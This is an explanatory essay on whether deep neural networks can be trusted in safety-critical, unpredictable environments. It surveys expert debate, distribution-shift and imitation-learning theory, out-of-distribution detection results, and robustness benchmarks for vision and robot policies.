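# Can deep neural networks be trusted in unpredictable environments?

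## The claim, the reply, and what trust means here

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers collect examples of inputs with the right outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until it reproduces those outputs, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Companies now build such networks into cars, medical software and factory robots, where a wrong output can injure someone. Computer scientists and safety engineers disagree about how far to rely on them for these uses, especially in environments that produce situations the designers did not foresee.

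### An exchange in *Communications of the ACM*

Lewis and Denning (2018) stated the doubt plainly in *The Profession of IT Learning Machine Learning*, published that December in the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. They observed that networks were already used in medical diagnosis and crowd surveillance, and that some military strategists talked of using them for automatic fire control. A network is "quite reliable when its inputs come from its training set", they wrote, meaning the examples the algorithm used to set the weights. But critical systems will meet new situations, and networks often respond poorly to those. They asked how anyone can know that a response will not cause a disaster, and wrote, "The answer is we cannot." They thought predicting a network's behavior from its weights was as hopeless as finding a person's motives in a brain scan. The only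 option they saw was to try the network on new inputs and build trust slowly.

A network computes a fixed function until someone retrains it, so anyone can find out how it responds to a particular new photograph by running it. But nobody has a short, usable description of how it would respond to all the photographs that no one has taken yet. Reliability on the training set is easy to achieve, since even a lookup table would have it. Networks are useful because they also do well on new inputs that resemble the old ones.

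The software engineer David Lorge Parnas replied in the February 2019 issue of Communications of the ACM. He argued that machine learning does not generally give the most reliable solution to a problem, and is often "a lazy programmer's way" of avoiding the work of understanding it. A trained network may also fail unexpectedly on data radically different from its training set. He added that conventional hardware and software could replace any trained network and behave identically. That is true, but an identical replacement would make the same mistakes. Lewis and Denning responded that they would have answered much as he did, except that getting a solution quickly is a powerful motive even when nobody understands the solution.

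In August 2019 another letter, *Case Against Mission Critical Machine Learning*, objected that both sides had placed the danger too far from normal conditions. It argued that learned systems, including commercial ones doing safety-critical work, can also fail in normal situations, on data "extremely similar" to the training set. If so, keeping a network in familiar surroundings does not make it safe.

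In the same issue, Parnas extended the complaint to other kinds of software. *Origins of RE for AI* (Berry, 2023), a set of slides on requirements engineering (the craft of stating what a system must do), quotes him as writing that the dangers "exist whenever a program's precise behavior is not known to its developers". Parnas held that developers of safety-critical products have a duty to know exactly what those products will do in all possible circumstances, but he conceded that with today's complex and badly structured software they rarely do. That makes the problem larger than neural networks, because much of the conventional software people already rely on fails the same test.

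### Cummings on brittleness

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, proposes a reason why unfamiliar inputs are so troublesome, which none of these letters explains. She calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. In her account, machine learning is brittle because it supplies only bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensor data. It lacks top-down reasoning, which uses expectation and experience to fill in what the sensors miss. A driver on a snowy road uses bottom-up reasoning to see fragments of a lane marking and top-down reasoning to infer where the rest must run.

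She sets this on a scale of four kinds of behaviour, extending an older taxonomy by Jens Rasmussen, with uncertainty rising at each step. Keeping a car between two lines takes skill, stopping at a stop sign means following a rule, working out that the red shape behind a branch is a stop sign takes knowledge, and sorting out several contradictory signs takes expertise. Learned systems do well at the bottom of the scale, in sunshine on well-marked roads, and Cummings grants that most driving may be at that level. When a system fails higher up the scale, engineers usually collect more examples of the failure. She compares this to putting a finger in a dyke, because each new sensor, and each new condition the sensor meets, needs its own examples.

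Cummings's cases show that vision systems of the time struggled with snow, foliage and odd poses. They do not show that learning "fundamentally lacks" top-down reasoning, because a network with too few snowy roads in its training set would fail in the same way. One case fits her thesis badly. A driverless shuttle and a slowly reversing tractor-trailer collided after the truck's driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would. The shuttle had no rule for the situation and, as she notes, could not drive in reverse. A hand-written program with the same gaps would have done no better.

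Views of the technology have also changed. The National Academies' expert committee report, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), says that foundation models, which are very large networks trained on immense data sets, have a versatility that could help where contexts vary. It also says that they invent false results, that people can manipulate them, and that their performance still falls short of safety standards. Cummings's account of the mechanism therefore looks too strong, but she is still right that, in practice, success in the low-uncertainty parts of a task is weak evidence of success in the high-uncertainty parts.

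### One network, first with photographs and then in a car

A *classifier* is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels. Suppose a company wants a classifier to sort street photographs into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". It collects 100,000 photographs that people have labelled and sets aside 10,000. The training algorithm uses the other 90,000 to adjust the network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers a score measuring how far the outputs are from the labels. The company then tests the trained network on the 10,000 photographs it set aside. The share that the network labels correctly is its *held-out accuracy*, the figure behind most claims that a classifier works.

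Suppose the figure is 97%. With 10,000 photographs, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 10,000), or about 0.17 percentage points, so the company knows the accuracy quite precisely, but only for photographs from the same mix. Suppose 95% of them show daylight, where the network is right 99% of the time, and 5% show night, where it is right 59% of the time. The average is 97%. A customer who uses the network half by day and half by night will get 79%, even though the weights are the same and there are no new kinds of photograph. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the mix of inputs in training or testing and the mix in use. The proportions can change, as they do here, or the network can encounter something that was in none of the training or test photographs.

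Now the company puts the network in a car, where its output helps decide when to brake and where to steer. This makes the network part of a *policy*, a network or program that chooses actions from what it observes. A mistake on one photograph had no effect on the next, but in the car a slight turn towards the kerb changes what the camera records a moment later. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because the system's actions affect its next inputs. If the human drivers who recorded the training images kept to the middle of the lane, the network has few examples of the view from beside the kerb and may do worse there, a weakness that held-out accuracy on the drivers' images does not measure.

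The company can narrow the problem by declaring an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, for instance dry city streets in daylight below 50 kilometres an hour. The National Academies committee uses a similar phrase, "operational domain", to mean the domain that the training data cover. A child in a carnival costume on a dry street at noon is inside the stated conditions but may be well outside the data. A list of road types and speeds can't exclude every such case, because a city street is an *open environment*, one whose possible situations nobody can list or sample beforehand. According to George Pappas, who chaired the committee, safety engineers tend to restrict the domain until they reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers try to build a model that generalises across all environments (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine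 Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

### New situations, feedback and adversaries

People use "unpredictable" for at least three troubles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Lewis and Denning were concerned with new situations, in which a network receives an input unlike its training data. Such inputs are unintentional and usually rare. More varied training data helps, and so does a device that detects novel inputs, to the extent that it works.

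Feedback occurs in a closed loop, where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. A driving system can help produce unfamiliar input by drifting towards the kerb or by braking in a way that changes what the driver behind does. Each output may look nearly right on its own, so a test that scores outputs one at a time can miss the problem.

Adversaries are people who look for inputs that make the system fail. Against them, a low failure rate is no longer reassuring, because a failure that would happen by chance once in a hundred million images can happen every time if someone finds it and can reproduce it. Parnas met an early version of this argument as an examiner of a 1967 thesis on a program that purportedly understood drawings and text. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls giving the program many examples on which it failed. The thesis supervisor, Herbert Simon, answered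 that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users". That may be a fair reply for a thesis, but for a car on a public road it assumes that nobody will try to make the system fail.

### What counts as trust

Some uses of the word "trust" go well beyond physical safety. *Trustworthy AI*, for example, includes fairness, accountability and explainability among the properties that AI systems need. Even when the question is only whether a system will hurt someone, people mean different things by the word.

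A system may be good on average. The evidence for that is its performance on a large sample from the conditions of use, and held-out accuracy is the simplest case. But an average can hide failures, as in the day-and-night example, where the network had good average accuracy but was wrong on four night photographs in ten.

Trust can also mean that the machine does better than the human alternative. Testing this requires an error rate for the machine and one for people, both from the same roads or the same patients. This standard is more forgiving than perfection and often more relevant to public policy. The machine's rate must also include errors made by the people who built it. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that automation moves human error from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, into the coding, where it lies latent and is harder to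 mitigate.

In its most demanding sense, trust requires that the system's failures stay below a stated limit in the worst case, across all the conditions it is meant for. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the National Academies committee, told Frueh that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, particularly where the risk is high. The limit can be a guarantee for every input in a defined set, or a maximum failure rate that holds separately in each condition, such as night and day. A low failure rate over all hours of operation does not meet this standard, because it is an average and changes if the mix of hours changes.

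Much of the disagreement comes from people using "trust" in different senses. For example, a robotaxi could crash less often than human drivers and still do something disastrous in a situation nobody tested.

### Ninety-seven per cent and one in a billion

The best-known attempt to quantify the gap comes from the National Academies. The committee writes that the best computer vision algorithm classifies 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition benchmark, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component is an error rate of one in a billion. Existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close that gap.

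The first number, 97.0%, must be *top-5* accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The committee's source is Tan and Le (2019), *EfficientNet*, whose best network reaches 84.3% *top-1* accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first choice of label is right. The smaller networks in the same paper show the usual gap between the two measures, and one with 80.1% top-1 has 94.9% top-5. The best network's first choice was therefore wrong about 16 times in 100, not three. (The paper was also about five years old when the committee finished its work, so "best-performing" is doubtful.) A car that must decide whether to brake cannot use five guesses without some rule for combining them. But ImageNet has a thousand categories, many of them breeds of dog, and confusing two breeds has no bearing on whether a network can find a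 pedestrian.

The committee gives no unit for the second number, so it could mean errors per decision, per hour or per something else. In civil aviation, where the figure is most familiar, it is the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Frueh's article describes it as a system being error-free 99.9999999% of the time, which is a different quantity.

The choice matters because a camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. One error per billion images would then mean one wrong image about every 9,300 hours of driving. One failure per billion hours is 108,000 times stricter.

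We also cannot convert errors per image into failures per hour by multiplication alone. One wrong image in the middle of a second of correct ones will usually do no harm. The danger comes when the network misses the same pedestrian for too long for the car to stop, say for 30 images in a row. If each image had an independent 3% chance of error, the probability of 30 misses in a row would be 0.03³⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which is effectively zero. If whatever hides the pedestrian in the first image also hides him in the other 29, the probability is 3%. Successive images are nearly identical, so the true probability is probably much closer to 3%, but we cannot calculate how close from an accuracy score on separate photographs.

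The committee is right that a good benchmark score gives no grounds for claiming a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion. But it would be wrong to divide one number by the other and conclude that networks are 30 million times too unreliable.

### The reply

The committee concluded that engineers must design systems that reach the target even though the learned components cannot, for instance by adding fault detection or other kinds of sensor. It did not rule out using networks in safety-critical work. This is the strongest answer to Lewis and Denning, and it accepts nearly everything they said. Even if nobody can predict the network's response to every new input, whether people are injured depends on the behaviour of the whole car, of which the network is one part.

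Let *n* be the number of encounters per hour in which a mistake could hurt someone, *p* the probability that the network errs in such an encounter for long enough to matter, and *q* the probability that nothing else then prevents the harm. The rate of harmful failures from network errors is *n* × *p* × *q* per hour. Critics of networks talk mainly about *p*. The reply is that society needs a limit on the product, and that engineers can work on all three terms. They can reduce *n* by choosing quieter roads and lower speeds, *p* by training the network better, and *q* through the design of the rest of the vehicle.

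Parnas supplies two of the best arguments for it. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, he describes a research laboratory that tried to build a robot to find tools in a heap on an assembly line. The best vision algorithms then available failed, so workers instead handed each tool to the robot, which put it away and recorded where. He concludes, "It is wiser to modify the problem than to accept a heuristic solution", where a heuristic is a rule of thumb that does not always give the right answer. An operational design domain modifies the problem in a similar way. Parnas also allows that heuristics are safe in some programs, such as when the specification (the precise statement of what the program must do) permits several acceptable solutions and the heuristic only picks among them. His objection therefore mostly does not apply to a network that only chooses among actions a simpler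 component has already cleared as safe.

Berry also argues against demanding certainty. Requirements engineers like to show that a requirement *R* follows logically from knowledge of the domain *D* together with a specification *S*. For a traffic light, *R* is that crossing traffic does not collide, *S* is that the two directions never show green together, and *D* is that drivers obey the signal. *D* was never certain, because at best a very high share of drivers stop at red. Conventional systems have therefore always relied partly on observed frequencies, and with a learned component, *S* also has to be checked by observation. Berry would write specifications for such components in statistical terms and test "the AI behaves as specified" like any other empirical hypothesis, with confidence intervals. An exchange in his 2019 seminar suggests that practice was far from this. He asked a doctoral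 student how developers know that their measures of performance are good enough, and the student said that they guess.

The same arithmetic shows how reliable the safeguards must be. If there are 20 risky encounters an hour and the network fails in one of every thousand, the rest of the system may let through only one in 20 million of the network's errors to keep harmful failures to one in a billion hours. A looser target, such as matching human drivers, relaxes that requirement in proportion, but keeping *q* low enough is still hard because it is the chance that the safeguards fail *given that the network has just failed*. Heavy snow that hides a pedestrian from the camera may degrade the laser scanner too. Engineers who measure each part's failure rate separately and multiply the results will therefore underestimate the chance that the parts fail together.

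Many safeguards also depend on detecting that a situation is unfamiliar. The National Academies committee acknowledges that methods for detecting novelty are valid only if the training data vary in all the important ways in which new situations will differ from old ones, and that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. This limitation also applies to the committee's own recommendation.

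## What mathematics says about changed inputs and accumulating errors

Testing a network on a sample of photographs is enough to estimate its accuracy, even if nobody understands its weights, so Lewis and Denning's comparison with a brain scan does not apply while the mix of inputs stays the same. The comparison starts to matter when the mix changes, and matters more when the network's own outputs change the mix.

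### When test and use match

The pedestrian classifier labelled 97% of 10,000 held-out photographs correctly. Let *p̂* be that measured accuracy and *p* the true accuracy over the whole mix. If the company drew its *n* test photographs independently from the mix, an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nt*²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives *t* = √(ln 40 / (2*n*)), which is 0.0136 for 10,000 photographs. So with 95% confidence, the true accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of 97%. The standard error of 0.17 points suggests a narrower margin of about a third of a point. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it holds for any accuracy and any sample size, without approximation.

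The formula does not contain the number of weights, so it applies equally to networks of any size. But the company must choose the network before looking at the test results. If it tries 1,000 networks on the same photographs and keeps the best, the inequality has to hold for all of them at once, and the margin grows only to √(ln 40,000 / 20,000), or 2.3 points. Halving the margin, however, takes four times as many photographs, and claims about very rare failures need far longer tests.

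None of this applies to a different mix of inputs. Basic conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels with a stated chance of including the right one, has the same weakness.

### When the mix changes

The mildest change is in how often each kind of input occurs. In the earlier example, night photographs went from 5% of the total to 50%. No kind of photograph became more than ten times as common, so errors can't have become more than ten times as common either. A 3% error rate in the test could therefore rise to at most 30% in use, and it actually rose to 21%. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a general theorem from this ratio, but point out that it doesn't apply in most cases of practical interest. Once a substantial share of inputs in the new setting never occurred in the old one, the ratio has no upper limit.

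The best-known result for that situation comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider someone who has labelled examples from an old setting and only unlabelled ones from a new setting. For every classifier in a given class, such as all the networks of one design, they prove that

error in use ≤ test error + ½*d* + λ,

plus a correction for finite samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

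The middle term contains *d*, a distance between the two settings. For any two classifiers from the class, the set of inputs on which they disagree has one probability in the old setting and another in the new one. The distance *d* is twice the largest gap between those probabilities for any pair of classifiers. Researchers can estimate it without labels, because checking whether two classifiers disagree doesn't require knowing the right answer. In practice, they train another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The distance is near zero if this classifier does no better than chance, but if it separates the inputs perfectly, ½*d* is 1 and the bound is useless because no error rate exceeds 100%.

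The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in the old and new settings that any single classifier in the class could achieve. It is large when the correct answers in the two settings are incompatible, for instance because labellers in the new city count cyclists as pedestrians and labellers in the old city did not. Estimating λ requires labels from the new setting.

To prove the bound, let *h* be the company's classifier and *h*\* the one that achieves λ. Whenever *h* is wrong on a new input, either *h*\* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the error of *h* in use is at most the error of *h*\* in use plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of *d*, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the old setting by at most ½*d*. In the old setting, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors there.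 The two errors of *h*\* add up to λ, so the error of *h* in use is at most its error in the old setting plus ½*d* plus λ.

The bound is true but often very loose. In the day-and-night example, the share of night photographs rises by 45 percentage points, so for a rich class of networks the bound is 3% + 45% + λ, or at least 48%, while the real error is 21%. Aaronson and colleagues give a more extreme example. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of cats and dogs, and yellow in every new one. A classifier can use that pixel to separate the old photographs from the new ones perfectly, so the distance is at its maximum and the bound allows any error rate, although no one seriously expects a practical system to fail because of one pixel.

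*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learning method can do without λ in general, even if every input has the same correct label in both settings. Its simplest example uses evenly spaced points on a line, which alternate between the old setting, where the label is 0, and the new setting, where it is 1. The classifiers in the example split the line at a threshold, so the distance between the settings is tiny when the points are close together. A classifier trained on the old points is still wrong on nearly all the new ones. The paper also covers a popular remedy, which gives more weight to the training examples that best match the new mix of inputs. For some pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, this greatly improves the result in one task and badly damages it in the other.

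In practice, the company can label some photographs from the new setting and measure accuracy directly. With 1,000 of them, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true accuracy there within 4.3 points of the measured accuracy, without needing *d* or λ. The bound is therefore less useful to a safety engineer than it may appear. When the company can sample and label data from the new setting, a direct test is better. In an open environment, the company can neither run that test beforehand nor estimate the distance.

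### Why acting is harder than labelling

In these examples the change came from outside. A policy in a closed loop can produce the change itself.

Engineers often train policies by *behaviour cloning*, which means recording an expert, such as a human driver, and training a network to output the action that the expert took in each recorded situation. Held-out accuracy then measures how often the network agrees with the expert in situations that the expert got into. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the loss in performance from this kind of imitation can grow with the square of the length of the task.

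Suppose that a run lasts *T* steps, that each step carries a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (failure), and that the copy disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in situations the expert encounters. Over one of the expert's runs, the chance that the copy would disagree at least once is at most ε*T*. If it never disagrees, its run is identical to the expert's. If it does, it may end up in a situation that appears in no recording. The training data don't constrain its behaviour there, so it may fail at every step from then on, for a total penalty of up to *T*. The expected extra penalty is therefore at most ε*T* × *T* = ε*T*².

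If ε = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000, the copy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, but ε*T*² is 1,000, which is the cost of failing at every step. The accuracy figure alone therefore doesn't rule out any outcome.

The copy's actual loss depends on what happens after a slip. Suppose that slips are independent and that the first one ruins the rest of the run, as when a car leaves the road. Then 63% of 1,000-step runs contain a slip, and the average loss across all runs is 368 steps. In a run of 100 steps the average loss is only about five, so a run ten times as long loses about 75 times as many steps. A short test drive would therefore greatly underestimate the loss on a long one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a less severe example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence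 from the item before. One slip can make all the later items wrong until a second slip happens to correct them. The paper's formula for this case gives about 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger, for "dataset aggregation". Engineers first train a policy on the expert's recordings, as before. Then they let that policy run, record the situations it reaches, and ask the expert what the right action would have been in each. They add these answers to the data, train again, and repeat. If the final policy errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra loss is at most about *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* = 1 and the same numbers as before, the extra loss is at most about one step in 1,000.

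The improvement in that formula depends on *u*. A drift towards the kerb has a small *u*, because a good driver can steer back within a second or two, but driving off a bridge has a *u* close to *T*, which removes the improvement. The meaning of ε has also changed, because it now measures errors in the positions the learned policy gets into. It may be much harder to be right 99.9% of the time in the odd positions a clumsy policy reaches than in those of a competent driver. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. Using it on a public road would mean letting a half-trained policy steer, with the expert ready to intervene.

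### When the extra loss disappears, and when it explodes

For more than a decade, many researchers accepted squared growth in error as inherent to plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it can often be avoided. Their training method minimises the *log loss*, as training for most language models already does. This penalty becomes very large when the network gives a low probability to the action the expert took. The penalties add up over a whole demonstration, so a policy that is confidently wrong at even one step scores badly on the whole demonstration. Foster and colleagues could therefore limit the chance that the copy disagrees with the expert *anywhere* in a run. The older argument limited the rate of disagreement per step and then multiplied by *T*, so the new approach removes one of the two factors of *T*.

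Foster and colleagues prove that if an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability 1 − δ a policy trained to copy the expert earns at most 8*R* ln(2*N*/δ)/*n* less reward than the expert does. Here *R* is the largest total reward possible in a run, *N* is the number of candidate policies and *n* is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.4% of the possible reward, whether the run has 100 steps or 100,000. (Real networks have vastly more than a million possible settings, so the figure only illustrates the formula.) This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, because a policy with error rate ε per step can still lose ε*T*² over *T* steps. Foster and colleagues show that good training on enough demonstrations produces a policy that does better than this.

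The result has conditions. The expert's policy must be among the candidate policies, which is doubtful if a human driver responds to a siren and the network has no microphone. The network must use the same weights at every step, as nearly all modern systems do. If the expert sometimes varies his actions at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. The copy must also operate in the same environment as the expert, so the theorem covers errors that the policy itself causes but not distribution shift from outside.

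The proof also depends on counting exact agreements. That works for chess moves or words, but a steering angle is continuous, and a network will almost never output exactly the expert's angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the loss can then grow exponentially, even in systems where any disturbance dies away quickly, whether the expert steers or nobody does, and where the expert's actions vary smoothly with the situation. For some of these systems, every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a similarly simple policy has an error in operation, over *T* steps, of at least a constant times 1.05^*T* times the achievable training error, up to a cap. Ignoring the constant and the cap, an error of 0.001 grows a thousandfold in about 142 steps.

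The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would make the other unstable. The demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell which system they came from. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would fail to imitate the expert. A policy that imitates the expert well makes one of the two systems unstable, so tiny errors grow. In a simulation of one such system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that outputting random noise, or nothing, eventually beat every learned policy.

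There are ways to avoid this error growth. Plain behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover the neighbourhood of the expert's path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for demonstrations recorded with random noise added to the expert's actions, so that the data show how the expert recovers. Unlike DAgger, this approach doesn't require questioning the expert repeatedly. Another way is *action chunking*, in which the network outputs several actions at once and the robot carries them out before using a new observation. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, meaning that disturbances grow unless corrected, no method can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case from demonstrations alone.

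Nearly all large robot-learning projects now use action chunking, and recent experiments suggest that the theory explains only part of its success. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. On average, a policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did at least as well as chunking. Part of the reason is that people react with a delay, so the observation from ten steps earlier predicted their actions best. Using old observations also reduced the build-up of errors. In some other settings, delay alone was not enough, and chunking had a further benefit similar to averaging several different policies. Acting on old observations has a drawback in an open environment, because a car that does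 so will brake late for a child who has just stepped into the road.

It's hard to say which theorem is closer to practice. Foster and colleagues also trained copies of an expert that controlled a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions, and the share of reward lost did not grow with the length of the walk. So errors don't normally grow exponentially in continuous control. But an engineer who has only the recordings may be unable to tell whether they will in a particular system.

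### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

Many safeguards require a network to detect unfamiliar inputs. A network can also learn to do this, but learning is harder because it has plenty of familiar examples to train on and no unfamiliar ones.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues ask when detecting unfamiliar inputs is possible in principle. They call detection learnable if some method's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of familiar examples grows, whichever unfamiliar inputs then appear from a stated range of possibilities. Detection is not learnable if that range includes everything. One reason is that the same photograph could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar source, and no detector can be right in both cases.

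Fang and colleagues prove that even when familiar and new inputs don't overlap, detection still fails for broad classes of classifiers with limited capacity, which normally include networks of a fixed size. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples don't show whether a gap contains more familiar inputs or something new. Fang and colleagues also find that for ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition, but this gives little assurance because "learnable" only means that the method succeeds with enough data, and there are more than 10^24,000 possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades.

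The paper also shows that detection can work when there are only finitely many possible familiar data sets and one classifier can do well on both the familiar inputs and all the unfamiliar ones that might accompany them. Detection can also work when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. The paper advises against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

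In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed the definition of learnability so that the number of training examples has no limit fixed in advance. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if the two are separated by a gap of at least some known width τ. The detector can then simply accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject all others. If the familiar region also has a limited size, the engineer can work out beforehand how many examples will suffice.

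That number may be enormous. Suppose a familiar input can be any combination of ten measurements between 0 and 1, and τ is 0.1 in each measurement. One training example covers at most a cube with sides of 0.2, so covering every combination takes at least 5¹⁰, or about ten million, examples. With 20 measurements, the minimum is about 95 trillion. Real photographs have many thousands of pixels but fill only a small part of the space of possible images, which is presumably why detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks. The width τ is a bigger problem, because nobody can confirm it from familiar data alone.

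### What the impossibility results leave open

These impossibility theorems show that for every learning method, there is some environment in which it fails. They don't show that all methods fail in the same environment, much less that a particular method will fail in a particular city. The interleaved points on a line are a valid counterexample, but streets don't have that structure.

*Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) shows that worst-case results can be far too pessimistic. The standard definition of learning, which dates from 1984, requires success on every possible mix of inputs, including mixes that no computer could generate in a reasonable time. The paper describes a task that needs exponentially many examples under that definition, but only a manageable number if a feasible process generates the inputs. The task is artificial, though, and in a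 second constructed task, a slightly more complex source of inputs raises the number of examples from manageable to exponential. An engineer who knows only that a feasible process generates the inputs therefore still can't tell how much data is enough.

Aaronson and colleagues offer a more usable kind of structure. They assume that the right answer depends on only *k* of an input's *n* features, and that the learner considers only classifiers that use at most *k* features. If the relevant features are distributed the same way in the new setting as in the old one, a classifier that fits enough training data will do well there too, however much the other features change. The extra training data needed when the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter grows only with *k* log *n*, so a million irrelevant features add little. This result handles the example of the red and yellow pixel,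 where the older distance was useless.

But the mix must also match on any feature that the *learned* classifier uses, whether or not it is relevant. A network could have learned to call the same animal a cat if the pixel is red and a dog if it is yellow. The pixel was red in every training photograph, so those photographs would never have revealed this rule. Restricting the number of features makes such rules less likely, and a rule that uses only the animal's shape meets the requirement. Engineers usually don't know which features a deep network with millions of weights uses, and they don't know how those features will be distributed in an open environment. To find out, they have to change the conditions and measure what happens.

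## Experiments that change the conditions

The mildest experiment of this kind makes no deliberate change to the conditions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered new test photographs for ImageNet, following the original collectors' procedure as closely as they could. Networks lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set, ImageNetV2. That is roughly ten times the sampling margin for 10,000 photographs, so chance can't explain the drop. The ranking of the networks hardly changed. The most likely cause of the drop is that the new photographs were slightly harder.

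Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built a test set called *ObjectNet* by paying people to photograph household objects at home, deliberately using unusual orientations, camera angles and backgrounds. Image classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects changes that arise in practice. In one of its ten data sets, classifiers learned to spot tumour tissue on slides from three hospitals. They were right about 93% of the time on other slides from those hospitals, but about 70% of the time on slides from a hospital outside the training data.

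Much broader training data reduced these losses. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, while earlier networks had used ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared CLIP with a conventional network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.2%. On ObjectNet, the conventional network scored 32.6% and CLIP scored 72.3%. Most of the loss on the 2019 tests has since disappeared. Meta's *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reaches 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on ImageNetV2 and 88.2% on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet score can be the highest because it covers only 113 categories, compared with ImageNet's thousand.

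But a collection of web images that large contains a bit of nearly everything, so the old tests may no longer contain anything unfamiliar to the network. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* by training CLIP-style networks on web photographs after filtering out drawings, paintings and other renditions. The networks then did much worse on renditions, so a large part of CLIP's apparent skill with unfamiliar styles had come from examples of those styles. This matters more for situations that nobody has photographed than for conditions such as night, where a company can easily find photographs to train on.

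### Robot arms in altered simulations

The most systematic closed-loop experiments use *vision-language-action models*, policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. Researchers usually compare them on LIBERO, a simulator in which an arm moves objects such as bowls and bottles around a kitchen or table. Many policies complete more than 95% of its tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks repeat the training tasks, with the objects moved by distances too small to see.

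*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered seven conditions, usually one at a time: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the object layout, the lighting, the background, the wording of the instruction and the image noise. The benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed under four of the changes. *LIBERO-Plus* tested the first three policies, and the last comes from *ΔWAM* (2026), a paper on policies that also learn to predict how the scene will develop.

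| Policy | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 28.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 68.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 74.2 |
| *ΔWAM* | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 58.4 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for some of them, such as turning the camera by two to ten degrees. Someone bumping the tripod in a workshop will move it more than that. Other changes are larger, moving the camera to as much as twice its original distance or far around the scene to a new angle. A person would still find these tasks easy, but an engineer who bolts the camera to the bench could reasonably ignore the larger movements. The benchmark also doesn't show how often any of these changes would happen in a factory.

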